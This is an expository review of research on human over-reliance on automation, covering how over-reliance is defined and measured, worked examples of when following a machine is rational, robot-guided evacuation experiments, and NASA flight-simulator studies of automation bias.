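# Over-reliance on technology in high-stakes settings: how far people depend on automated systems and which designs reduce it

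## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course. The crew did not step in, and the ship ran aground.

Reliance on technology means acting on a machine's output, or leaving a task to it, instead of using one's own judgement or checking. The machine may be an autopilot, an alarm, a robot, a diagnostic program or an AI system that gives advice. Reliance is neither good nor bad by itself. Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the machine when it is right and the person is wrong. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) contrast the *Royal Majesty*, a case of over-reliance, with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential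 benefit.

Overtrust is the belief that a machine is more capable or reliable than it is. It does not always lead to over-reliance, because the machine may happen not to fail or a workplace rule may require a check. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's actual reliability.

Other terms describe what people do. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information from other sources. It can lead a doctor to make a commission error, such as prescribing a wrong dose because the software recommended it, or an omission error, such as missing a dangerous drug combination because the software gave no warning. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its failure rate warrants.

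Researchers use these terms differently. *Overtrusting Robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes automation bias as thinking technology more capable than it is, which makes it nearly a synonym for overtrust. Participants in the workshop behind the paper had trouble finding necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. Readers comparing two studies therefore have to check what each one measured.

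### Where the ideas come from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that automation leaves operators with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

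Taking over from an automated system is hard because manual skill deteriorates without use, and the operator has to step in when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also saw a problem that training cannot remove. Operators must judge whether the computer is working well, even though the plant installed it because it does the job better than they do.

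Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined four terms in *Humans and Automation* that the field still uses. "Use" means voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" is neglect or under-use. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most alerts are false. Later writers call the result alert fatigue, where people respond less to warnings after many have proved false or unimportant. The fourth term, "abuse", refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

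Lee and See then asked how much reliance is appropriate. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do. Someone may correctly believe that a system is right nine times in ten but be unable to tell when it is wrong.

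### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of over-reliance often conflate three claims: that people follow machines by default, that they fail to notice when a machine is wrong, and that they can no longer do the task without it. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

To test whether people follow machines by default, an experimenter needs a situation in which people can see that the machine conflicts with something else, such as a sign, an instrument or their own judgement, and are free to choose which to follow. The most direct comparison gives people identical advice and varies only whether they are told it came from a machine or a person. Evidence that people stop using a machine after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, counts against a general tendency to follow machines.

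How often people follow an automated system does not show why they follow it, because several causes produce the same behaviour. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) separates three of them. Operators may not recognise that they can choose between the machine and manual control, they may misjudge how good each option is, or they may knowingly pick the one with the worse expected outcome. Only misjudgement comes from a mistaken belief, so better information about the machine's reliability would do little for the other two.

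Experimenters measure failure to notice by planting faults. They make the machine err or fail to give a warning, then compare how many faults people catch with the machine running and how many they catch when doing the task by hand. A poor result need not mean that people prefer machines, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention would produce one by itself. People who notice faults may still choose badly. In the 2016 guide-robot study, people followed a robot in an apparent emergency after watching it make mistakes.

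Researchers can test for loss of skill by taking the machine away and comparing the person's performance with their own earlier performance, or with that of people who kept practising. The person also needs time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge describes how operators of manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over abruptly from an automatic system has not had that time, and may perform badly even with their skills intact. A poorly handled takeover after an accident is therefore weak evidence of lost skill, and a test that gives people time to take in the situation first provides much stronger evidence.

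### Why a high rate of following can be right

Suppose a machine and a person each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right in 90, the person alone would be right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 100), only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2.

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the machine disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 26 cases. In the 2 cases where both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the person gets no warning of the error and cannot correct it by choosing between the answers.

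A person who always follows the machine gets 90 right, and one who never follows it gets 80. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 85 on average. A person who sides with the machine in the 18 disagreements where it is right and against it in the 8 where it is wrong gets 98.

So a person who always follows the machine does better than one who ignores it or one who takes a middle course. Each of the 8 catchable errors is still a case of over-reliance, but always following is the best habit available to someone who cannot tell the 8 from the 18. Even a perfect chooser ends up with the machine's answer in 92 of 100 cases, so a finding that people followed a machine 92% of the time is, on its own, compatible with flawless judgement.

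Assuming that the person's and the machine's errors are independent tends to overstate how many of the machine's errors the person can catch, because people and machines often make mistakes on the same cases. If all 10 of the machine's errors fell among the person's 20, the person would never be right where the machine was wrong. However vigilant they were, they could not do better than always following the machine, at least while they used only the judgement they already had.

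### A test for designs

Overriding a machine means setting aside its output or taking back control. Designers try to encourage this at the right moments, for instance with an override cue, a signal that the machine may be wrong in this case or that the person can take over, and how.

Let h be the share of the 8 catchable machine errors that the person overrides, and f the share of the 18 correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides. Starting from the 90 that always following would give, each rescued case adds one right answer and each wrongful override takes one away:

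right answers = 90 + 8h − 18f

Overriding helps only if 8h exceeds 18f, where h is the share of the 8 catchable errors a person catches and f is the share of the 18 correct outputs they wrongly override. This means h must exceed 2.25f. A person who catches 4 of the 8 catchable errors breaks even if they wrongly override 4 of the 18 correct outputs, about 22%. If they catch all 8, overriding helps only if they wrongly override fewer than 8 correct outputs.

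Most people already override the system sometimes, so an evaluation of a design has to measure how it changes both shares. If a warning raises h from 25% to 50%, people catch 2 more errors, and an experimenter could truthfully report that the warning reduced over-reliance. But if the warning also leads people to reject 3 more correct outputs, they end up with one fewer right answer than before. An experiment that counts only the errors caught cannot detect this.

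As machines improve, people must get better at telling a machine's errors from its correct answers. With the same person and a machine that is right in 99 cases of 100, only the machine is right in 19.8 cases on average and only the person in 0.8, so h must exceed 24.75f. That requires near-perfect discrimination, which is hard for someone who sees an error once in a hundred cases.

The threshold for h falls when a missed machine error does more harm than a wrongful override. If it does c times as much harm, the gain becomes 8hc, the loss stays at 18f, and h need only exceed 2.25f/c. When a missed error is ten times as harmful, h need only exceed 0.225f. Once c passes 2.25, even a person who overrides blindly, with h equal to f, does better than one who always follows. A design that would be a nuisance in a spelling checker may therefore be worth having in a cockpit. The factor c is a simplification,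 since in medicine or defence the harm depends on the kind of mistake (a missed tumour, a needless operation) and not only on whose mistake it was. The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes.

### What the measures record

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found little agreement on what to measure. Ten of the studies count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person was wrong to begin with. In the worked example, the person who always follows the advice has 10 cases of over-reliance under this definition, compared with 8 under the definition used above. Another ten studies count only cases where the person started with the right answer and gave it up. The remaining two belong to a line of work that calls switching from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance".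 Rates of over-reliance from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Stated trust, a rating on a questionnaire, is the easiest measure to collect. It is evidence about overtrust but poor evidence about over-reliance, and it can mislead badly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Aroyo and colleagues describe another in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants judged it less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with most of the requests, some of which damaged property or leaked information.

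Studies that observe whether people follow the machine usually report the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the machine's. This measure looks more solid, but it can overstate reliance because two competent parties agree most of the time anyway. In the example, a person who never looks at the machine's answer still matches it in 74 of 100 cases.

Measuring what people do after they disagree with the machine removes that overlap. The person answers first, then sees the machine's answer and may revise. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer. For numerical answers, *weight of advice* measures how far the person moves toward the machine's answer, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved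 halfway.

Neither figure depends on whether the advice was any good. The table applies the measures to five ways of handling the 26 disagreements.

| At the 26 disagreements, the person | Right answers out of 100 | Final answers matching the machine | Switches to the machine | Catchable errors overridden (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always follows | 90 | 100 | 26 | 0% | 0% |
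| never follows | 80 | 74 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| tosses a coin | 85 | 87 | 13 | 50% | 50% |
| follows 18 times, choosing as badly as possible | 82 | 92 | 18 | 0% | 44% |
| follows 18 times, choosing perfectly | 98 | 92 | 18 | 100% | 0% |

The last two people have the same agreement fraction and switch fraction, and together they gave 16 right answers. They differ in which disagreements they resolve by switching to the machine's answer.

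Two measures now common in the field do detect this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes they are based on: a person who starts out right and sees wrong advice can keep their answer or switch to the advice, and so can a person who starts out wrong and sees correct advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the formulas. Relative self-reliance is the share of the first kind of case in which the person keeps their answer, which is h. Relative AI reliance is the share of the second kind in which the person switches, which is 1 − f.

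When relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance are reported side by side, readers may weigh them equally, and the example shows why that is a mistake. A design that raises relative self-reliance by 20 percentage points and lowers relative AI reliance by 10 gains 1.6 right answers but loses 1.8. That is a net loss of 0.2, although the design looks like a clear improvement if the two measures count equally.

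Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split a person's shortfall in two. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell which cases the machine is better at. Someone who follows the machine in 13 disagreements, as the coin-tosser does, could get at most 93 right by choosing them perfectly. So of the 13 points separating the coin-tosser from 98, 5 are reliance loss and 8 are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues use a fairer ceiling than 98, which a person could reach only by knowing the answers. Their ideal decision-maker knows only the odds on each case.

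The two-step procedure has drawbacks. Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the procedure, so their results may understate over-reliance in workplaces where the machine's answer appears at once. The procedure also requires advice to disagree with, so it misses omission errors in which the machine gives none. Finally, a participant who works through 20 cases with the machine in the example meets only one or two catchable errors, and an experimenter who wants more has to use a machine that fails more often than the real one would.

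Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, avoids some of these problems, but researchers need to compare it with the machine's accuracy alone as well as the person's. If a person gets 80 answers right alone and 90 with a machine, they may still have contributed nothing, because the machine might have gotten 90 right without them.

When a system gives no advice to accept or refuse, as with a ship's navigation display that looks normal, researchers can measure how people check it. They can record whether people open the underlying data, compare a second instrument, or look at the display at all. But people can look at a reading without noticing what it shows, as Bainbridge's log-keepers did, and more checking is not always better. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer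 added to their workload. To judge whether someone is complacent, a researcher needs to know, in addition to how often the person checked, how often the system fails, how quickly a fault becomes dangerous, and what else the person had to attend to.

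## Evacuation experiments with guide robots

People leaving a building in an emergency tend to use the door they came in through. When a crowd does this, the door becomes a choke point, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. Alan Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give this as background for building robots that guide people out. Such a robot can help only if people follow it, but following one that has failed is dangerous, so Wagner and his colleagues staged emergencies at the Georgia Institute of Technology to see what people would do.

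Other engineers have taken the results as a warning. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on how robots should behave around evacuating crowds, favors robots that keep out of people's way over robots that guide them, partly because people may blindly follow a malfunctioning robot.

### The 2016 Georgia Tech study

Paul Robinette, Wagner and three colleagues reported the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They did not tell the volunteers that it involved an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they asked each person to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side.

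The main comparison had two groups of 13 people. The robot took an efficient route to the conference room for one group, but for the other it made obvious mistakes on the way, such as entering the wrong room and driving in a circle twice.

Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. A volunteer who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. The robot's white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the doorway the volunteer had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

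All 26 people followed the robot. Robinette had expected that those who had just watched it blunder would not.

The 100% figure excludes four people. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions two who never left the conference room and two whom the researchers removed from the study. Counting the two who stayed as not following the robot lowers the rate to 26 of 28, or 93%.

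Thirteen people are also too few to show that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference. If seeing those mistakes lowered the chance of following the robot from 100% to 85%, all 13 people would still follow it about one time in eight (0.85¹³ ≈ 0.12). The result is strong evidence that most people in this situation follow a robot that has made mistakes, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate drop.

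### Robots that had broken down or pointed to a dark room

The researchers then gave 16 more volunteers stronger reasons for doubt. Wagner's slides list three conditions:

- **Broken robot.** The slides give no number, but the totals imply five people. The robot failed before the emergency and then gave directions during it.
- **Immobilized robot.** Five people took part. Georgia Tech Research Institute's account does not separate this condition from the broken robot. It describes a robot that stopped moving, after which an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down.
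- **Incorrect guidance.** Six people took part. During the emergency the robot pointed them toward a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and only three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main comparison followed the robot, so the five who didn't were all among the other 16 volunteers, of whom 11 (69%) followed it.

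According to the paper's abstract, a majority of participants in the dark-room condition did not leave the way they had come in. This does not necessarily mean that a majority followed the robot, since it would also include anyone who stood next to it and waited. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports only that "some" went toward the dark room, and adds that obvious errors during the emergency itself were what made people question the robot. So what people saw affected whether they followed the robot. The one condition in which the robot was plainly wrong had six participants, and at least some of them did not do what it indicated.

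### Later physical tests

Wagner moved to Pennsylvania State University, where his group ran a larger series of experiments. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm while 112 unsuspecting people were taking part in a human-robot experiment. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Some people were alone and others were in groups. The researchers also compared a single robot that led people all the way with a team of robots that passed them from one to the next.

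Overall, 95.28% of participants followed the guide robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers probably left a few people out of the count.

The group's *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes one condition in detail. An experimenter met each of 14 participants at the entrance, introduced the robot, said that it would guide them to their task, and left. The robot led them to a cubicle, where they sat to read an article. Four minutes later an experimenter triggered the smoke alarms, and the robot, which another person was steering, turned to the door and gestured toward it. Twelve of the 14 followed it to the far exit. Both exits had clear exit signs, and the researchers gave participants no reason to prefer one to the other.

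The 2025 study *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated this kind of test in virtual reality. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. Participants again followed a robot to a reading task, heard a fire alarm and saw the robot head for a distant exit instead of nearer, familiar ones. Their exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were close to those in the physical version.

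These tests make it hard to dismiss the 2016 result as a chance finding from 26 people. They provide much less evidence about over-reliance, because the robot led people to a real exit. In the 2023 series, the designers hoped that many people would follow the robot. Wagner's group used nearly the same behaviour as evidence of overtrust in 2016 and of effective guidance later.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner's 2021 review, describes a physical test with a much lower rate. In this experiment, by Boukas and colleagues (2015), a robot guided people in a simulated evacuation. It shortened evacuation times and influenced about 12% of the evacuees. "Influenced" may mean that the robot changed where people went, which is a stricter measure than the share who ended up at the robot's exit because it excludes those who would have gone there anyway.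 The review calls this the only test of a physical robot with human evacuees outside Wagner's own research, so the high rates come from a single line of work.

### Virtual mazes

People behave differently when the robot is on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online workers to find the exit of a virtual maze twice. Before each round, the workers chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot either went straight to the exit, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

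The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds, and 84.9% of the 106 participants chose the robot in the first round. In the other, they told 129 participants to act as they would in a real emergency and said they would survive only if they got out in time. Of these participants, 69.8% chose the robot. Many participants in the emergency version wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

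The versions diverged further once the robot had failed:

| | Chose the robot again after it guided them well | Chose the robot again after it guided them badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus version | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Emergency version | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in both versions. In the bonus version, many people said they did not trust the robot but used it anyway.

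Their comments help explain this. Of the 31 people in the emergency version who used the robot again after it had failed them, 13 cited curiosity, eight thought it did better than they would alone, and six hoped it would improve, according to the paper's summary. Those who were curious did not necessarily think the robot was reliable, and those who preferred a poor guide to none may have been right, since the maze was unfamiliar. Participants had been told that about half of people survived without the robot, so after seeing it fail once, they had little basis for judging which option was better.

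In the pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues had to drop four kinds of robot failure because participants did not notice, or took too long to notice, that anything was wrong. In one of these failures, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

### Crowds and earlier mistakes in a simulated office

In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), Nayyar and Wagner added a competing source of directions, which the maze had lacked. They recruited 480 online workers in the United States and assigned 60 to each of eight conditions. Each participant followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. In half of the conditions, the robot took a longer route, driving a figure eight around an office. Participants then answered a question about the robot's performance, and a screen displayed an emergency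 announcement and a 40-second timer.

In half the conditions, a single robot waited at the door, then led the way to an exit on the right. In the other half, robots stood at the junctions and pointed toward the next robot or the exit. Some participants also saw a crowd of simulated people running to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away. The table gives the share of participants who followed the robot or robots.

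| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots only point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 12% | 3% |

When the guide robot made a mistake, the share of people who followed it fell by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 with one. One explanation is that people who doubt a robot keep following it until they see a better option. If so, a robot's record matters most when people have an alternative, and people in an experiment without one will seem not to care about the robot's record.

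When robots only pointed and a crowd ran the other way, 87% of participants followed the crowd if the robot had made no mistake and 90% if it had. This is poor evidence that people prefer humans to machines, because a moving crowd suggests that several people believe there is an exit that way, while the robot is a single source. Nayyar and Wagner declined to run significance tests between the crowd and no-crowd conditions because, they argue, the crowd's movement gives participants extra information.

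Someone following a robot that leads can see where to go next, and the leading robot in this study stopped or came back if the participant fell behind. Wagner's review notes that a person walking between two robots that point the way may not be able to see the next one. Some participants counted as not following may have been lost or out of time.

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), from Wagner's group, describes a simulation in which most people followed the crowd. Its planned next steps include physical tests in which confederates (people secretly working for the experimenter) ignore the robot. These tests would be important because real evacuations usually involve other people, and the 2016 volunteers faced the robot alone.

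People also stop following a robot when doing so means giving up something they want. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 participants had three minutes to escape from a smoke-filled school on a screen, with a robot that knew the way. They could pick up items along the way, each worth more than the last, but lost the whole bonus if they did not get out in time. In the first round, a robot that kept pulling toward the exit got people out more effectively than one that waited until they were ready. The risk in this setting was under-reliance, because people had a motive to ignore correct directions. In the 2016 study, by contrast, following the robot only required volunteers to walk to another door.

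### Whether the people who followed were wrong to

It is not clear that the robot in the main 2016 comparison was wrong, or that the volunteers could have done better without it. The robot pointed to a back exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through. Even without a robot, a cautious person might have avoided that hallway. A robot labelled as an emergency guide might also get information from the building's alarm system about which way was safe. The volunteers could not check this in the time available, and nothing they could see contradicted it.

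The robot's earlier mistakes are evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is can be debated. A reader commenting on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, argued that guiding someone to a meeting room and guiding someone to an exit are the same task, so failing at one predicts failing at the other. This is right about navigation, since a robot that gets lost in an office may get lost on the way to an exit. But the volunteer also has to judge whether the robot has information about where the fire is, and a detour to the wrong room is weak evidence about that.

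The people in the dark-room condition had much better evidence that the robot was wrong, because they could see no apparent way out where it was sending them and they knew of a door that worked. Anyone who followed it there was over-relying on it and might have died if the fire had been real. The study's evidence of over-reliance therefore comes mainly from some of these six people rather than from the 26 who usually get the attention.

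**The study had no comparison group that faced the same smoke without a robot.** All 42 volunteers, across the main comparison and the three exploratory conditions, had a robot, so the study cannot show how many people it diverted. People tend to leave a building the way they came in, which suggests that most would have gone back through the front door and that the robot probably changed what many of them did. But that tendency was observed in evacuations of other buildings, and here the smoke was on the familiar route. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (Robinette and Howard, 2012), an early screen-based study, did include a comparison, with each of its 15 volunteers going through one scenario without a robot and six with one.

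**The volunteers may have been obeying the experimenter.** The researchers had told them to follow this robot, and it was still giving directions when the alarm went off, so they could have followed it simply to keep doing as they were told. They could also safely assume that a university would not let its equipment lead them into a real fire.

An experiment that Wagner describes in his slides suggests that wanting to please an experimenter does not fully explain why people comply with robots. Booth and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask students to let it through a secured door. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and they had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. However, holding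 a door for a robot differs from trusting it to know the way out, and people may do it out of politeness or curiosity.

**The volunteers may not have believed in the fire.** Wagner's slides report low scores on a realism scale, although people did report more confusion. This weakens the overtrust interpretation, because Robinette and colleagues use a definition of trust that applies only when a person has put something at risk. A volunteer who suspected a drill risked nothing, so their choice of door did not show trust in the robot.

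The samples were mostly young. Most of the 42 participants were college students. The 14 people in the 2023 condition ranged in age from 20 to 65 but averaged 28.5, and the online workers in the maze experiments averaged about 31. These samples don't resemble the residents of a high-rise block, some of whom are old or disabled and may depend more on a guide.

### The researchers' explanations

One of the two explanations the Georgia Tech researchers offered for the high rate of following is that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority. Some volunteers said they followed it because of its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, according to Engadget.

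People may also rely too much on robots because they overestimate what robots know. Wagner said that people seem to believe that robots know more about the world than the robots actually do and never make mistakes. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) also says that people may credit a robot with knowledge it lacks.

These explanations predict different responses when the robot points to a blocked room. If people follow the robot because they assume it knows something, they should stop, because they can see that it doesn't. If they follow because it is in charge, more of them should still go along. In the dark-room condition, some people went along and others did not, but with only six participants, this result favours neither explanation.

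Wagner's slides suggest a simpler explanation based on attention. Few volunteers noticed the exit sign, and most focused on the robot, a moving, brightly lit machine that was hard to ignore in a smoky hallway. People who never noticed the sign were not choosing the robot over it. A better-lit sign might have changed their behaviour without changing what they thought of robots. However, attention cannot explain everything, because they also knew about the door they had come in by.

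The volunteers also said they trusted the robot, which the researchers treat as evidence of overtrust. But people asked to explain what they have just done may accept an explanation suggested to them. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) question the common practice of using compliance to measure trust, and observe that participants in such experiments typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system.

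The researchers have continued to hold that people overtrust robots in emergencies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes their conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) treats the tendency to overtrust as established but describes much about its causes as speculative, including the role of people's general attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and how human the robot looks. Wagner repeated in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people rely on robots when they should not.

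The evidence suggests that people alone in an unfamiliar building will nearly always go where a guide robot directs them if the direction is plausible, and that some will go even if it is not. It is unknown how many would follow an implausible direction.

### Why physical and screen studies disagree

The online workers most comparable to the 2016 volunteers who saw the robot make a mistake are those who also saw a mistake and then met no crowd. All 13 volunteers followed the robot, compared with 60% of these online workers when a robot led the way and 19% when robots only pointed. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the true rate were 60%, everyone in a group of 13 would follow about once in 800 tries.

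Misunderstood gestures are also an unlikely cause. Before the evacuation tests, the Georgia Tech team showed people robot designs on a screen, over a remote link and in person. According to Wagner's slides, results for how well people understood the robots were consistent across the three formats.

Wagner favours stress as the explanation. His review describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and reacting to a robot "without consideration of its performance", and his slides suggest that virtual tests may not capture how an emergency feels. Stress would explain why a robot's bad record mattered in virtual tests but seemed not to matter in a smoky hallway.

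Two findings weaken the explanation that people followed the robot because they feared a real fire. The volunteers in the hallway did not rate the emergency as very realistic. And in the 2025 replication, people in virtual reality, who knew they were in no danger, chose exits much as people in the physical building did. If fear were the reason, they should have followed the robot less. Virtual reality can still produce some alarm, so these findings do not rule out stress, but they suggest looking at what the physical and virtual-reality tests share and the online studies lack.

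One possible explanation is that the encounter was more immersive. In both experiments, participants walked behind a robot that seemed to be in the same space, heard an alarm and saw the robot move off. Online workers pressed keys and watched a timer, much as in a video game. Several participants in the maze experiment compared it to a video game.

Another difference is when participants made their choice. The maze participants answered a survey about whether they trusted the robot, then picked an option from a menu before they started. Just before the emergency, participants in the office study also answered questions about the robot's performance. Such questions remind people of the robot's mistakes and prompt them to deliberate. The 2016 volunteers also filled in a survey about robots, but they then read a magazine article and had to decide on the spot.

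The exits also differed. In the physical tests, the robot led to a real exit with a sign or a clear route. In the simulated office, both exits were out of sight, so participants who ignored the robot had to guess, and those who followed it had no confirmation until the end. Going by its published summary, the virtual-reality replication did not include a robot that had made mistakes. It shows that headsets reproduce people's response to a competent robot, but not whether they reproduce the response to an incompetent one, which is where the physical and online results conflict most.

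An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running the same scenario in a building, in a virtual-reality headset and on a screen, with the same exits and the same earlier mistakes by the robot. If people often follow the robot after a mistake in the building and the headset but rarely do so on the screen, immersion or the format of the choice explains the difference. If they often follow it only in the building, stress or the experimenter's presence becomes a more likely explanation. Giving half of the people in the building a survey about the robot would show whether prompting them to think about its record is enough to produce the online result.

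An experiment can test for over-reliance only if people can see that the robot is wrong, as they could in the dark-room condition. Three comparison groups would help explain how many people follow it. The first would have no robot. The second would get the same wrong directions from a human guide, because the existing studies don't show that people follow a robot more readily than they would follow a stranger in a high-visibility vest. The third would be told beforehand that the robot has no information about the fire. This warning should greatly reduce following if people follow the robot because they assume it has such information, and should matter less if they follow because it seems to be in charge.

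Such an experiment would need more people than the physical tests have had. Researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 80% in the share who follow the robot, at the usual 5% significance level. The whole 2016 study had 42. Each person has to come alone, without knowing what the experiment is about, and nobody can take part twice.

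## Laboratory experiments with decision aids

Decision aids are programs that recommend an action or warn of a problem. Unlike the 2016 evacuation study, experiments with these aids often include a comparison group that does the same task without the aid. The experimenter decides in advance where the aid will fail.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka ran a series of these experiments for NASA with Kathleen Mosier and others. *Automation*, her final report to the agency, describes 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

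The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a careful participant could have caught every failure.

People with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. General inattention cannot explain the difference, because both groups did the same task. People with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map contradicted each one.

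Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these three percentages as cause for alarm about cockpit design. These percentages exclude the 88 events on which the aid worked. The table gives average scores for all 100 events. The unaided score in the third row comes from subtracting the other two from the total.

| Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
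|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), people with a very but not perfectly reliable aid handled five more events correctly over the whole session than people without automation. The claim in the abstract that people without automation did better is true only of the events where the aid failed.

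The aid raised the score by about 0.13 per event when it worked and lowered it by about 0.52 per event when it failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have raised the average score as long as it failed on fewer than about one in five events.

A participant who always followed the aid without looking at a gauge would have gotten 88 right. Participants averaged 88.7, barely better than the aid alone. On average, they caught 5.7 of its 12 failures but got five of its 88 correct announcements wrong, though some of those five were probably slow or mistaken button presses rather than deliberate overrides.

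On average, participants guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, so telling them its true error rate might have increased their over-reliance.

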